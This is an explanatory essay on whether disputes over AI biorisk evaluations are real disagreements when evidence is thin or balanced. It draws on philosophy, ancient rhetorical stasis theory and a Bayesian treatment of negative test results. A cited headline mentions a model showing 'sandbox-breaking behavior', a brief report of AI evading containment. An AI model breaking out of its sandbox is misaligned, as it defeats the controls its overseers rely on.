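# Disputes about AI risk when evidence is sparse or evenly balanced: is there a genuine disagreement?

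## What would count as a real disagreement about an AI risk?

Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test new models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. People then argue over the results. Often one side has almost no data, or both sides have evidence of about the same strength, and people have long suspected that arguing in such conditions is useless. Some ancient teachers of rhetoric held that such questions should not be debated, and many philosophers now would tell both parties to stop believing either answer. Whether they are right depends partly on what a disagreement is.

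Suppose three people are discussing whether a new AI model gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen (a virus or other microbe that causes disease). Anna says it does. Similar models beat experts on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, so she thinks a beginner who has the model is far better off than one who doesn't. Boris says it doesn't, because growing a virus takes hands-on skill that no amount of text can supply. Clara has read everything they have read, and says nobody has shown that the model gives substantial help.

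Despite appearances, Anna and Boris may not disagree, and Clara may disagree with one or both of them rather than staying out of the dispute.

### Four situations that sound alike

Philosophers usually start from three attitudes to a claim. A person can believe it, disbelieve it, or suspend judgment, which means considering it and neither believing nor disbelieving it. Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as probabilities. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain tomorrow is fairly sure it will rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) counts any difference in credence as a disagreement, though in a slightly artificial sense of the word.

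Anna and Boris clearly disagree if they mean the same thing by every word and her credence in the claim is 0.8 while his is 0.1. They hold incompatible views about the model, and a good enough experiment would count heavily against one of them.

Anna and Boris may not mean the same thing by "help", though. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use LLMs and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The LLM users were no more likely to finish the core tasks, but they tended to get further through the intermediate steps. This supports Anna's view if "help" means getting further, and Boris's if it means finishing. They can both accept all the results and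 disagree only about what "help" means.

"Novice" is just as loose. Most of the participants in that trial were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology tasks done on a computer, counted as novices 10 people from subjects such as English and philosophy and another 47 with science backgrounds and programming experience. "Uplift" is the field's term for how much better a person performs with an AI system than without one. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have no consensus on how much uplift is meaningful.

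Anna and Boris could also agree entirely about the model but disagree about what to do. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, but it applied its stronger safeguards anyway. Two people might both accept that statement, share a credence of 0.2 that the model is dangerous, and still disagree about the safeguards, because safeguards can also hinder research. The filters that screen users' requests to Claude Fable, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Such a disagreement can always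 be restated as one about whether the claim "we should apply the safeguards" is true, but that claim is about the company's conduct, and the two people may still agree about the model.

Clara's case is harder. Ferrari (2022), in *Disagreement and suspended judgement*, discusses a similar trio of equally competent detectives. One believes that a man called Mike is the murderer, one believes he isn't, and one suspends judgment. Ferrari quotes the philosopher Seth Yalcin, who thinks that a person without a view doesn't disagree with those who have one. Someone with no idea where a stranger parked her car, for example, doesn't thereby disagree with the stranger about it. The undecided detective also accepts nothing about Mike that contradicts what the others accept.

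Ferrari replies that suspending judgment involves refraining from judgment, not just lacking a view, and that a person can refrain only from something she has considered. She is then committed to taking neither side, which conflicts with both the believer's commitment to the claim and the disbeliever's commitment against it. The detectives would therefore give a jury conflicting advice. One would say to convict Mike, another to free him, and the third to keep him in custody while the investigation continues. Ferrari also stipulates that all three reached their verdicts soundly, so people can disagree in his sense without any of them being at fault.

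The jury example is persuasive, but it relies on differences in action, and people can recommend different actions while agreeing about the facts. A simpler reason to think that Clara disagrees with Anna is that "Nobody has shown it" is a claim about the evidence, which Anna presumably rejects because she thinks the written tests do show it. Whether Clara disagrees with Boris depends on his reasoning. He might grant that nobody has shown it and say no for that reason, in which case he and Clara disagree about whether that inference is any good. A passer-by who had never heard of the model would not disagree with any of them.

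### Beginning a debate, settling it, and acting

Once we know that two people disagree, we still have to ask whether they can begin a debate, whether they can settle it, and whether someone must act before they settle it. People confuse these questions, but answering one often doesn't answer the others.

In the ancient theory, a debate starts when one party contradicts what the other has stated. The precise question in dispute is called the issue (in Greek, *stasis*), and ICAR's *Stasis* recounts that some questions were thought to be ones that could not have an issue. Anna and Boris's dispute seems to have one, since she affirms something and he denies it.

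Feldman argues in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* that two people can rationally resolve a disagreement by both suspending judgment, so neither side has to win. If Anna and Boris both suspended judgment, as Clara does, their dispute would be resolved in Feldman's sense without anyone finding out what the model can help a novice do. That is a reasonable way to end a conversation, but it doesn't much help a company that has to decide on Monday whether to release the model.

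The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor, Laksha, who must either keep a patient on medication or operate. Her colleagues all think it is too close to call. Laksha should suspend judgment about which treatment is better, but she still has to treat the patient one way or the other. If she spends days thinking it over, she has in effect decided against surgery for those days. A developer that can't make up its mind about a model is in the same position, because withholding the model, releasing it with safeguards and releasing it without them are all actions.

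### Too little evidence, or too even

Laksha's evidence is balanced, since the considerations for surgery are about as strong as those for medication. Nothing in the story suggests that the doctors lack information. *Persistent disagreement*, Seminar's essay on what people should believe when they differ, gives an example in which the evidence is sparse instead. Two people argue over whether Liberia has any effect on the value of the US dollar. Both rely on the same few considerations, which may not even be relevant, and once they notice how little they have to go on, it becomes clear that neither has any idea.

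Suspending judgment looks sensible in both stories, and all the parties might report a credence of about 0.5, but their positions are very different. One good economics paper could change minds about Liberia, while Laksha's colleagues could read another study and stay roughly where they were because they already have a lot of relevant evidence (philosophers call the amount of relevant evidence its weight). If nobody has ever watched a novice use the new model in a laboratory, Anna and Boris are in the same position as the people arguing about Liberia. If there were instead two large trials of equal quality, and one found a clear gain for the model's users while the other found none, they would be in Laksha's position. Actual disputes about AI are messier than either case, for reasons that depend on how the testing works.

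### How a dangerous capability is tested

A capability evaluation tests whether a model has a particular ability, and how much of it. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a good example because it is the largest public one on novices in a physical laboratory.

Evaluators begin with a task that can stand in for the harm, because they can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues used five tasks: measuring out small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus that causes no known disease, and measuring RNA. Cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production formed the core sequence. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it.

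There also has to be a comparison group. A model that recites a correct laboratory protocol adds little if a search engine would have found the same page. In the trial, 4 of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core sequence (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). There was no uplift on that measure, but so few people finished that the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. At the internet group's observed rate, they estimated about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

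They therefore pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the fact. They estimated that LLM access multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modest reduction in success, no effect, and more than a doubling. The result does make a fivefold improvement look unlikely for these models and these users, a conclusion no one could draw from written tests alone.

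"With these users" matters because results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to do the most it can. A poor result may only mean that nobody asked the model properly. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse, and tried different prompts and supporting software. It still described the results as a lower bound on what the model could do. The volunteers in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using LLMs, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. OpenAI was trying to find the most the model could do, while the trial measured how much LLMs helped fairly ordinary beginners.

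How a task is scored can change what its results seem to show. In the DNA assembly task, 60 people in the LLM group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so most of the failures seemed to come from poor lab technique. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. Many people had requested the right DNA fragments along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, which puts the success rate among them at 41% (12 of 29). Part of the failure therefore lay in bad advice from the models, and the reanalysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential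 mistakes. The 41% is a best case, because nobody can know how many of the others would have failed at the bench even with the right fragments and method.

What happens next depends on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability is roughly Anna's claim that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI decided to *treat* ChatGPT agent as High because earlier models were already close to the threshold and this one was somewhat better. In July 2026 it was likewise "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry. It went further on computer security with a later model, writing in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra "meets" the higher, Critical threshold. That is a claim about what the model can do. Clara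 could support a decision to treat a model as High without changing her mind about its capabilities, because the decision doesn't require her to believe that the model meets the threshold.

Thresholds are often vague, and they change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among its changes from the previous report. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the second of its biology thresholds. In one exercise with a virus that infects bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, but no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the verdict but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have changed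 it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission, from about the same time, that it has no indicative threshold yet for "concerning uplift" on one simulated laboratory test.

These passages come from system cards, the reports in which developers describe how they tested a model and what they did about the risks before release. Outside bodies also do some of the testing. Help Net Security reported that the UK AI Security Institute was among those that examined Mythos 5.2 before its release. But the developer's report is the main evidence that most people who argue about a model will see.

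### Why direct evidence is scarce

No responsible laboratory will let novices try to make a real pathogen from start to finish, though that would be the obvious way to find out whether a model helps them. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says an attacker would have to obtain materials, design and build the agent, test it, turn it into a weapon and release it. She calls the risk across that whole path really hard to test, and says that researchers rely on "snapshots" of parts of it. The trial by Hong and colleagues is one such snapshot. It left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants worked on separate tasks without joining them into a single project.

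Study results also go out of date quickly. The volunteers finished in August 2025, and the paper came out the following February, after developers had released newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate worst-case risk. Some findings are never published. OpenAI had two experts in pandemic science try to get dangerous ideas from GPT-6.2 Astra. It published their overall verdict, that the model was weak at this, but withheld the specifics because they could be hazardous. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders can't check the verdict.

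People fall back on experience instead. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues (2026) draw on about 60 years of collective laboratory work to argue, against reassurances like Boris's, that the simplest route to misuse takes only foundational skills. Their testimony is informed and has some value, but it doesn't measure what any model adds.

There is also no record of disasters to count. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October 2026, states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a biological weapons project or deploying a pathogen, and treats the danger as serious but yet to materialize. There is some real-world evidence, though. Anthropic had announced a month earlier that it blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development",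 according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Because those users were already scientists, the episode bears on whether people may use these models for such purposes, but hardly at all on what a novice could do with one.

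## Which questions did ancient rhetoricians say could not be debated?

Hermagoras of Temnos, a Greek teacher of rhetoric in the second century BC, listed four kinds of question that had no issue to debate. *Classical Systems of Stases in Greek* (Nadeau 1959) summarises them. One is the "deficient" question, which has too little evidence to make a case. Another is the balanced question, on which the evidence is so evenly matched that nothing can decide it. These sound like the positions Anna and Boris could be in if they had no good trial of the new model, or two good trials that pointed opposite ways. If the summary is right, Hermagoras would have said they had no issue to debate in either case.

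He probably meant something narrower. The surviving handbooks allow debate even when there is very little evidence, and they reject a balanced question only when the two sides are equal in every respect that anyone could argue about.

### From charge and denial to an issue

Nadeau uses the example of a killing to explain how an issue arises. A prosecutor accuses the defendant of killing a man, and the defendant answers that he had a right to. Both accept that he did the killing, so the issue is whether he had the right. The defendant then cites an old rule of the road that allows a person to kill someone lying in ambush. If the prosecutor accepts the rule but says there was no ambush, the issue becomes whether the dead man was lying in wait. At each step, they set aside what they both accept and argue about the first thing they don't.

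Quintilian, a Roman teacher of rhetoric in the first century AD, reported that teachers disagreed about where in this sequence the issue arises. Some placed it at the first pair of contradictory statements (he had the right, he didn't have the right), and others at the first specific point of defence, which here is the ambush. Nadeau remarks that ancient and modern writers largely agree on what an issue is, wherever they place it.

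Consultus Fortunatianus, who wrote a late Latin handbook in questions and answers, told his readers to find the issue by comparing the charge with the denial, which an advocate can do before calling any witnesses. In *Zu einigen Stellen in der Ars rhetorica des Consultus Fortunatianus*, Riesenweber (2026) interprets a damaged passage to mean that the same comparison also shows whether a dispute has an issue at all.

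Hermagoras sorted issues into four kinds: fact, definition, quality, and objection to the proceedings. Hermogenes of Tarsus revised the system about three centuries later. His *On Stasis*, translated by Malcolm Heath, has examples of each kind.

In an issue of fact, the parties dispute whether something happened. For example, a man is caught burying a fresh corpse in a lonely place and charged with murder. It is clear that he buried the body, but not that he killed anyone. In an issue of definition, the parties agree about what happened but dispute what to call it. If a man steals private property from a temple, they might dispute whether he is a temple-robber, who faces death, or a thief, who repays double. In an issue of quality, they also agree on what to call the act but dispute whether it was right, as when a farmer disinherits his son for studying philosophy.

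An objection concerns whether the court should hear the case. Suppose a court acquits a man of murder, and he later consults an oracle. The god replies that he gives no oracles to murderers. When prosecutors charge the man again, he appeals to a law against trying anyone twice on the same charge.

Some ancient teachers denied that an objection to holding a trial was an issue, since its whole purpose is to stop the trial. The *De rhetorica*, a Latin handbook traditionally ascribed to Augustine and translated by Díaz y Díaz in *Aurelio Agustín*, gives a good answer: if a defendant could stop a case merely by not wanting it to go ahead, there would be no litigation. Someone usually opposes him, and the two then dispute whether to hold the trial. So people can argue about whether a question is fit for argument, and if someone tells Anna and Boris that theirs isn't, they can deny it.

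The four kinds of issue fit disputes about AI testing fairly well. Anna and Boris have an issue of fact if they disagree about what novices can do with the model. If they only disagree about whether the model "helps" novices who get further with it but don't finish, they have an issue of definition.

### The four classes

Hermagoras's book has not survived. According to Nadeau, scholars have pieced his system together from sixty quotations in later writers. Woerther (2011) notes in *La materia de la rhétorique d'après Hermagoras de Temnos* that the oldest and least incomplete reports come from Cicero, in the first century BC, and from Quintilian. *Aition and AITIA in the theory of Status* describes the reconstruction of the book as tentative and controversial, so any confident account of what he meant by a one-word label deserves some suspicion.

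Besides deficient and balanced questions, his list had one-sided questions, where everything tells in favour of one party, and insoluble questions, where nobody can reach a conclusion. The stock example of an insoluble question is a dream in which Alexander the Great receives a warning not to trust dreams. He asks for advice. If his advisers tell him to heed the warning, they are telling him to trust a dream. If they tell him to disregard it, they are telling him not to trust a dream, which is what the warning said. (They could, of course, tell him to distrust dreams for some other reason.)

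The *De rhetorica* explains the four classes more fully. Scholars disagree about whether Augustine wrote it. The historian Henri-Irénée Marrou thought that nothing in it was Augustine's, while the philologist Karl Barwick was not convinced by attempts to prove it inauthentic. The dispute matters little here, because both thought it drew heavily on Hermagoras, and the modern edition of Hermagoras's fragments includes its chapters on questions without an issue.

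### Missing evidence or missing circumstances?

The *De rhetorica* calls a question deficient when it lacks part of its circumstances. The book lists seven of these: who, what, when, where, why, how, and by what means. If a case lacks a person or a cause, the parties have nothing to contest. According to the book, a teacher could never set such a case as an exercise, because nobody can imagine a theme without circumstances, but a clumsy advocate sometimes brings one before a judge.

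An earlier chapter shows what he means. "A father disinherits his son" is not yet a controversy, because nothing has happened to make the father do it. It becomes one once we add that the son swore never to marry and that his father disinherited him for it. The first version lacks a reason for the father's act rather than evidence about it. Father and son could agree completely about what happened and still have no dispute until somebody supplied the reason.

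Hermogenes describes a class of questions that Heath translates as "uncircumstantial", using the example of a man who disinherits his son for no cause. Nadeau connects this class with Hermagoras's deficient question and explains it as "deficient in evidence; without motivating circumstances", which combines two different defects. A modern teaching guide, *Canons of Rhetoric*, leaves out the circumstances and defines the deficient question as a disagreement that rests on inconclusive evidence. It includes any thoroughgoing induction in this class, which would leave most of science with no issues to debate. Its example is that people cannot prove inductively that they are mortal while they are still alive.

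The older explanation seems more likely to be right. Two handbooks, written in Hermagoras's tradition but centuries after him, illustrate the defect with nearly the same story about a father and a son, and the story has nothing to do with proof. Hermagoras might still have used the word more broadly than these handbooks do.

The difference matters for arguments about AI, although the ancient writers and their editors don't make this comparison. Someone who says only that a model is dangerous, without saying whom it would help, to do what, or how, may well have raised a deficient question. Anna's claim about novices and pathogens isn't deficient, because it is definite enough for Boris to deny, however few experiments anyone has run.

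### What Hermogenes required

Hermogenes set three conditions for an issue. The question must involve a person or an act, or both, that someone can judge. Both sides must have persuasive arguments that differ from each other and have some force as proof. The verdict must not be obvious or decided in advance, and the jury must be able to reach one.

A question that breaks any of these conditions has no issue. His list of such questions keeps Hermagoras's four kinds (one-sided, wholly equivalent, insoluble and uncircumstantial) and adds four more. In a reversible question, each party's argument turns against him. An implausible question would be one about Socrates keeping a brothel, and an impossible one would be about the tiny island of Siphnos debating the conquest of Greece. His example of a disreputable question is about a man who hires out his wife as a prostitute and sues a client for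 not paying.

The questions on this list are there for different reasons. The husband's suit has an issue in the ordinary sense, since one man says the other owes him money and the other could deny it. Hermogenes seems to have excluded it because he thought decent people shouldn't argue it. The story about Socrates is on the list because of what everyone already believes about him, and if good evidence of a brothel turned up, there would be a real question to debate. Implausibility may be a reason to give a claim low credence, but it's a poor reason to say there is nothing to discuss.

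A question did not need strong arguments on both sides to be debatable. Hermogenes' example of a one-sided question is the case of a brothel-keeper who lets ten drunken young men into his house, traps them and kills them. All the arguments belong to the prosecutor. But the *De rhetorica* quotes someone, whom its translator takes to be Hermagoras, as saying that he would accept a case if the defendant had anything defensible to offer, even if it was only moderately convincing. He would refuse a case only if it was indefensible throughout.

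Hermogenes likewise treats some very uneven cases as usable. In one example, the politician Critias takes refuge at the statues of two men whom Athens honoured, and the Athenians consider whether to drag him away. Hermogenes calls the question "ill-balanced" but says that teachers set such questions as exercises anyway. Nadeau explains that in this class the evidence is much stronger on one side, but the weaker side could still win. The ancient writers therefore required that there be something to say for each side, even if one case was much stronger.

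### Demanding proof is part of the debate

A man goes missing, and a prosecutor charges his son, who has a reputation for loose living, with murder. There is no body, and the father may still be alive. If a lack of evidence could make a question impossible to debate, it should do so in this case.

Some teachers thought the case had no act for a jury to judge. Hermogenes disagreed, arguing that the disappearance is itself an event and that the son has plenty to say about it. The son will begin by demanding that the prosecutor first prove that anyone killed his father. Hermogenes treats this demand as a standard opening in a dispute about fact. It is fairly weak, because it doesn't rest on a law or another document, but he says it gives the defendant some help. The son still has to explain the disappearance and answer the rest of the prosecutor's case.

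The demand for witnesses works similarly. In a poisoning case with no witnesses, the defendant asks who gave the poison, what it was, and where, how, when and why it was given. A prosecutor who can't produce a witness doesn't have to withdraw. He replies that facts are more trustworthy than witnesses, who can be persuaded or may want to please someone. If there are witnesses, the defendant attacks them as biased, bribed, or too old or young to trust. So the parties argue about whether evidence is missing and how much that matters, using the same kinds of argument they use about everything else.

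Hermogenes allows charges on even slighter grounds. In one example, Pericles, the Athenian leader, enters fifty talents in his accounts for "necessary expedients", and someone charges Archidamus, a king of Sparta, with taking a bribe, although the entry doesn't mention him. Hermogenes concedes that evidence from what other people have done has less force than catching a man with a corpse. This weakens the prosecutor's case, but he still has one to argue.

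Clara's remark that nobody has shown it resembles the son's opening demand, though Hermogenes doesn't draw this parallel either. Clara is asking Anna to produce something, and Anna can answer that the written tests are enough. Hermogenes doesn't settle who ought to win if Anna can't produce it. That depends on the burden of proof, and he is advising speakers on both sides.

### How equal the two sides have to be

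Hermogenes's wholly equivalent question concerns two rich young men with beautiful wives. One night each catches the other coming out of his house, and each accuses the other of adultery. The *De rhetorica*, which also makes the men neighbours, sets out their argument. One says that the other is young, and so likely to have had adultery in mind, but the other is just as entitled to say the same of him. They can also trade the same remarks about opportunity and about what each was doing out at night. They never reach a point on which they differ, because any accusation or defence that one man makes applies equally to both.

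But elsewhere Hermogenes changes one detail, making one of the husbands poor and the other rich. Their acts are still equivalent, so the speakers cannot argue from the acts, but he says they can argue from the difference between the men. A speaker can ask which of them was more likely to want another man's wife, or more able to get into another man's house.

Hermogenes treats several other pairs of mutual accusations the same way. In the most famous, the Athenian politicians Demosthenes and Aeschines return from an embassy to Philip of Macedon and accuse each other of taking bribes. Demosthenes has been burying gold, and Aeschines has written a speech defending himself against a corruption charge that nobody has yet brought. Neither can gain by demanding witnesses, since the other can demand them too, so Hermogenes tells both speakers to leave that demand out. They can still argue about motive,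 means, and why an innocent man would bury gold or write his defence in advance.

If the two politicians are nameless, nothing distinguishes one from the other, so arguments from motive and means are also unavailable, but the gold and the speech remain. In another case, a war hero dies with signs of poisoning, and his stepmother and his captive concubine accuse each other. The evidence about the death is the same for both women, and only their motives and means differ.

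| Accusers | Do the people differ? | Do the acts differ? | What they can argue about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demosthenes and Aeschines | Yes | Yes | Everything except the demand for witnesses |
| Two nameless ambassadors | No | Yes | The gold and the prepared speech |
| Stepmother and concubine | Yes | No | Motive and means |
| Two rich young husbands | No | No | Nothing |

Only the last of these has no issue. Evidence that balances overall is much more common, and Hermogenes doesn't say that it prevents debate. Two large, equally good trials of an AI model could reach opposite results but differ in whom they recruited, what tasks they set, and how they trained people to use the model. On his principles, those differences would give the two sides a great deal to argue about, though he never had to apply them to such a case.

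The two husbands' accusations don't contradict each other, since both men could be guilty or both innocent. Each accusation alone is an ordinary question of fact, and an uninvolved third person could prosecute either man in the usual way. But the husbands can't argue the case against each other, because anything either one says also counts against himself.

### Arguments that turn around

Hermogenes explains the reversible question with a story about money. One man demands repayment of a loan with interest. The other says the money was a deposit he was keeping safe, so he owes no interest. Before the dispute is settled, the assembly cancels all debts. The first man now says the money was a deposit, since the decree doesn't cover deposits, and the second says it was a loan, which the decree has cancelled. Each man now makes his opponent's earlier claim, so his own earlier claim can be used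 against him.

Teachers disagreed about how to classify this case. The *De rhetorica* uses it as the example of an insoluble question, because the judge has no basis for a verdict. This seems too strong. The money was either a loan or a deposit when it changed hands, and a receipt or a bystander could show which. The question looks insoluble because the two men have discredited themselves and the story supplies no evidence except their word.

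The story of Corax and his pupil Tisias seems to be a better example of reversal than of balance, which is how *Canons of Rhetoric* classifies it. Corax promises to refund his fee if a pupil loses his first court case. Tisias never pleads a case, and sues for the refund. Tisias argues that if he wins, the court has awarded him the money, and if he loses, Corax owes it to him under the guarantee because he has lost his first case. Corax replies that if Tisias wins, the guarantee gives him nothing because he has won his first case, and if he loses, the court has refused him the money. The court is supposed to have thrown them both out.

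This case has no missing fact that a witness could supply. Each man relies on the court's ruling for one outcome and on the guarantee for the other. If the judges first decided whether the ruling or the guarantee takes precedence, one of the men would have to lose. The case is difficult because nobody has settled that question, and the two men could debate it.

Most reversals are less drastic. A prosecutor says that a rich young man keeps gazing at the acropolis (the citadel of Athens) and weeping, so he must be plotting to become a tyrant. The young man answers that a plotter would hardly give himself away like that. Hermogenes calls this the "persuasive defence" and lists it among the normal headings for a dispute about fact. People do the same with an AI test result when both sides claim it as evidence for their view.

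A defendant can't always turn the evidence against him into evidence for him. Suppose lightning strikes Pericles' house and exposes a thousand suits of armour. Pericles can't say that a man planning a tyranny would never have collected arms, because anyone planning a tyranny needs them. He can only say that people collect arms for other reasons too, which merely weakens the evidence against him.

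### Outside the courtroom

The ancient writers were mostly thinking about trials, which have to end in a verdict, so Hermogenes made it a condition that the jury could reach one. But a divided jury didn't show that a question had been unfit for debate. The *De rhetorica* gives the case of Orestes, who killed his mother to avenge his father, as a familiar example of a controversy, and in the legend the judges split evenly and the goddess Athena broke the tie in his favour. A court could also resolve the case of the two young husbands by acquitting both, if it required an accuser to prove his charge.

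Hermogenes was probably writing for people who practised speeches on imaginary themes, which educated men did for training and entertainment. The theme fixed the facts. Speakers could invent an innocent explanation for the tears at the acropolis, but they couldn't send someone to search for the missing father or ask the husbands' servants what they had seen. No new evidence could tip a perfectly balanced case. In real life one more piece of evidence often would, and arguing is one way to find out which piece is needed.

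Some disputes fell outside the theory. Fortunatianus's *Ars rhetoricae* restricts the orator to questions that anyone can understand, such as what is fair and good. The *De rhetorica* does the same. If two people disagree about how many pounds an object weighs, or how many feet long it is, they have a conflict, but not one for an orator. The reason it gives is that nobody need be ashamed of not knowing a weight, whereas everyone thinks he can tell justice from injustice.

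How far a model raises a novice's success rate looks more like a question about weight than one about justice. Hermagoras might have told Anna and Boris that they needed a measurement, which a teacher of rhetoric could not provide, but this would not imply that they had no disagreement. Whether a company should release the model is much closer to the subject of rhetoric, since it concerns what is right and advantageous.

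Modern writers have mostly kept the search for the issue. Hoppmann's *A Modern Theory of Stasis* (2014) describes the theory as a set of tools for finding the vital issues when one person accuses another, which is close to the ancient purpose. Nadeau points out that legislatures still debate policy under ancient headings, such as whether a proposal is just, needed and workable. He doubts that modern writers could improve much on the theory.

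*Canons of Rhetoric* keeps the four classes of question without an issue but gives a new reason for avoiding them. It says such questions produce no new information and don't change how anyone sees the matter, so they are useful only for distracting people. This complaint about wasted time is sometimes fair. It would apply to two people who spend an hour repeating the same few considerations about an untested model, but not if one of them demanded proof and the other ran an experiment.

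## Is a lack of evidence for a danger evidence against it?

Suppose Boris says that the new model wouldn't help a novice make a pathogen, because nobody has shown that it would. Clara agrees that nobody has shown it, but doesn't think we can conclude anything about the model from that. Logic textbooks would call Boris's reasoning an argument from ignorance, the fallacy of inferring that a claim is false because there is no evidence for it, or true because there is no evidence against it.

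Scientists often reason like Boris, though. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir note that this kind of argument has been considered a fallacy since John Locke in the seventeenth century, which might surprise researchers who routinely draw conclusions from negative evidence. A doctor who sees no fracture on an X-ray tells the patient that there isn't one, and she is usually right. If she hadn't taken the X-ray, it would still be true that nobody had seen a fracture, but she would have no good reason to tell the patient that there wasn't one.

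### When the argument is reasonable

In *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995), the philosopher Douglas Walton defends many everyday arguments from a lack of evidence, though he counts the Salem witch trials among their misuses. One argument he accepts is that nobody has ever proved that the fungicide quintozene harms people, so it doesn't. This is reasonable if toxicologists have studied quintozene, because it then relies on what they know from their experiments as well as on what they failed to find, but it is worthless if they have never looked. So we have to ask how thorough the search was and whether people stopped too early.

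The usual condition for accepting an argument from ignorance is that people would know the claim was true if it were. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* describes this as the mainstream approach and objects that some good arguments from ignorance don't meet the condition. Legal presumptions may be an example. Tuzet (2015) argues that a lack of evidence can support two kinds of conclusion in a trial, one about what is plausibly true and another about what the court should take as true. The second depends on who bears the burden of proof, and a court can reach it without anyone having searched hard for evidence.

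Tuzet also warns against confusing the absence of evidence with negative evidence from a test. People who say there is "no evidence" that a model is dangerous may mean either that nobody has tested it with novices, or that somebody has and the novices did no better. Boris has a much better argument in the second case.

Some philosophers still think the argument from ignorance is a fallacy. Adler (1998), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, sets it out in three steps: nobody has proved the claim false, so it is possible, so it is reasonable to believe it. He thinks much of its appeal comes from slippery uses of "possible". But he distinguishes it from arguments that rely on an absence of evidence, so he needn't object to the doctor's reasoning from the X-ray. His disagreement with Walton seems to be partly about which arguments count as arguments from ignorance.

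Adler's version tempts people who are worried about AI. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. That may be a good reason for precautions, but it isn't a reason to think the models probably would help. Someone who treats it as one makes the same kind of mistake Boris would make if he relied on tests nobody had run.

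### How much a negative result is worth

Whether people "would know" about a danger is usually a question of degree, so the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn analyse the argument in terms of probability. In their Bayesian approach, a person revises her credence in a claim by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) concludes that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments rather than unsound ones. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) extends the approach to other supposed fallacies, such as begging the question, and argues that arguments of the same form can be strong or weak depending on their content.

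To apply this to a test for a dangerous capability, we need the credence in the danger before the test, the test's sensitivity, and its false-positive rate. The sensitivity is the probability that the test detects the capability if the model has it. The false-positive rate is the probability that the test raises an alarm if the model doesn't have it.

If 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, the credence that any one of them is dangerous is 20%. A test with a 5% false-positive rate flags 40 of the 800 harmless models and passes 760. If its sensitivity is 90%, it flags 180 of the dangerous models and passes 20. Of the 780 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, or 2.6%.

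If the sensitivity is only 30%, the test misses 140 of the dangerous models. Then 900 models pass, and 140 of those (15.6%) are dangerous. Someone who started at 20% should barely change her estimate.

The general formula, where P is the credence before the test, S the sensitivity and F the false-positive rate, is:

credence after a negative result = P(1 − S) / [P(1 − S) + (1 − P)(1 − F)]

If S is 100%, the result is zero, because people would know about the danger if it existed. If S is 5% or lower, a dangerous model is no more likely than a harmless one to set off the alarm, so the lack of an alarm is not evidence against danger.

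| Sensitivity | Credence after a negative result | Credence after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6% | 82% |
| 60% | 9.5% | 75% |
| 30% | 15.6% | 60% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |

(All rows assume a prior credence of 20% and a false-positive rate of 5%.)

Anna and Boris could therefore both start at 20%, accept the same negative result, and end up at 15.6% and 2.6%, because he thinks the test is sensitive and she doesn't. Both have reasoned correctly, and they can argue about the test's sensitivity by looking at how the evaluators ran it.

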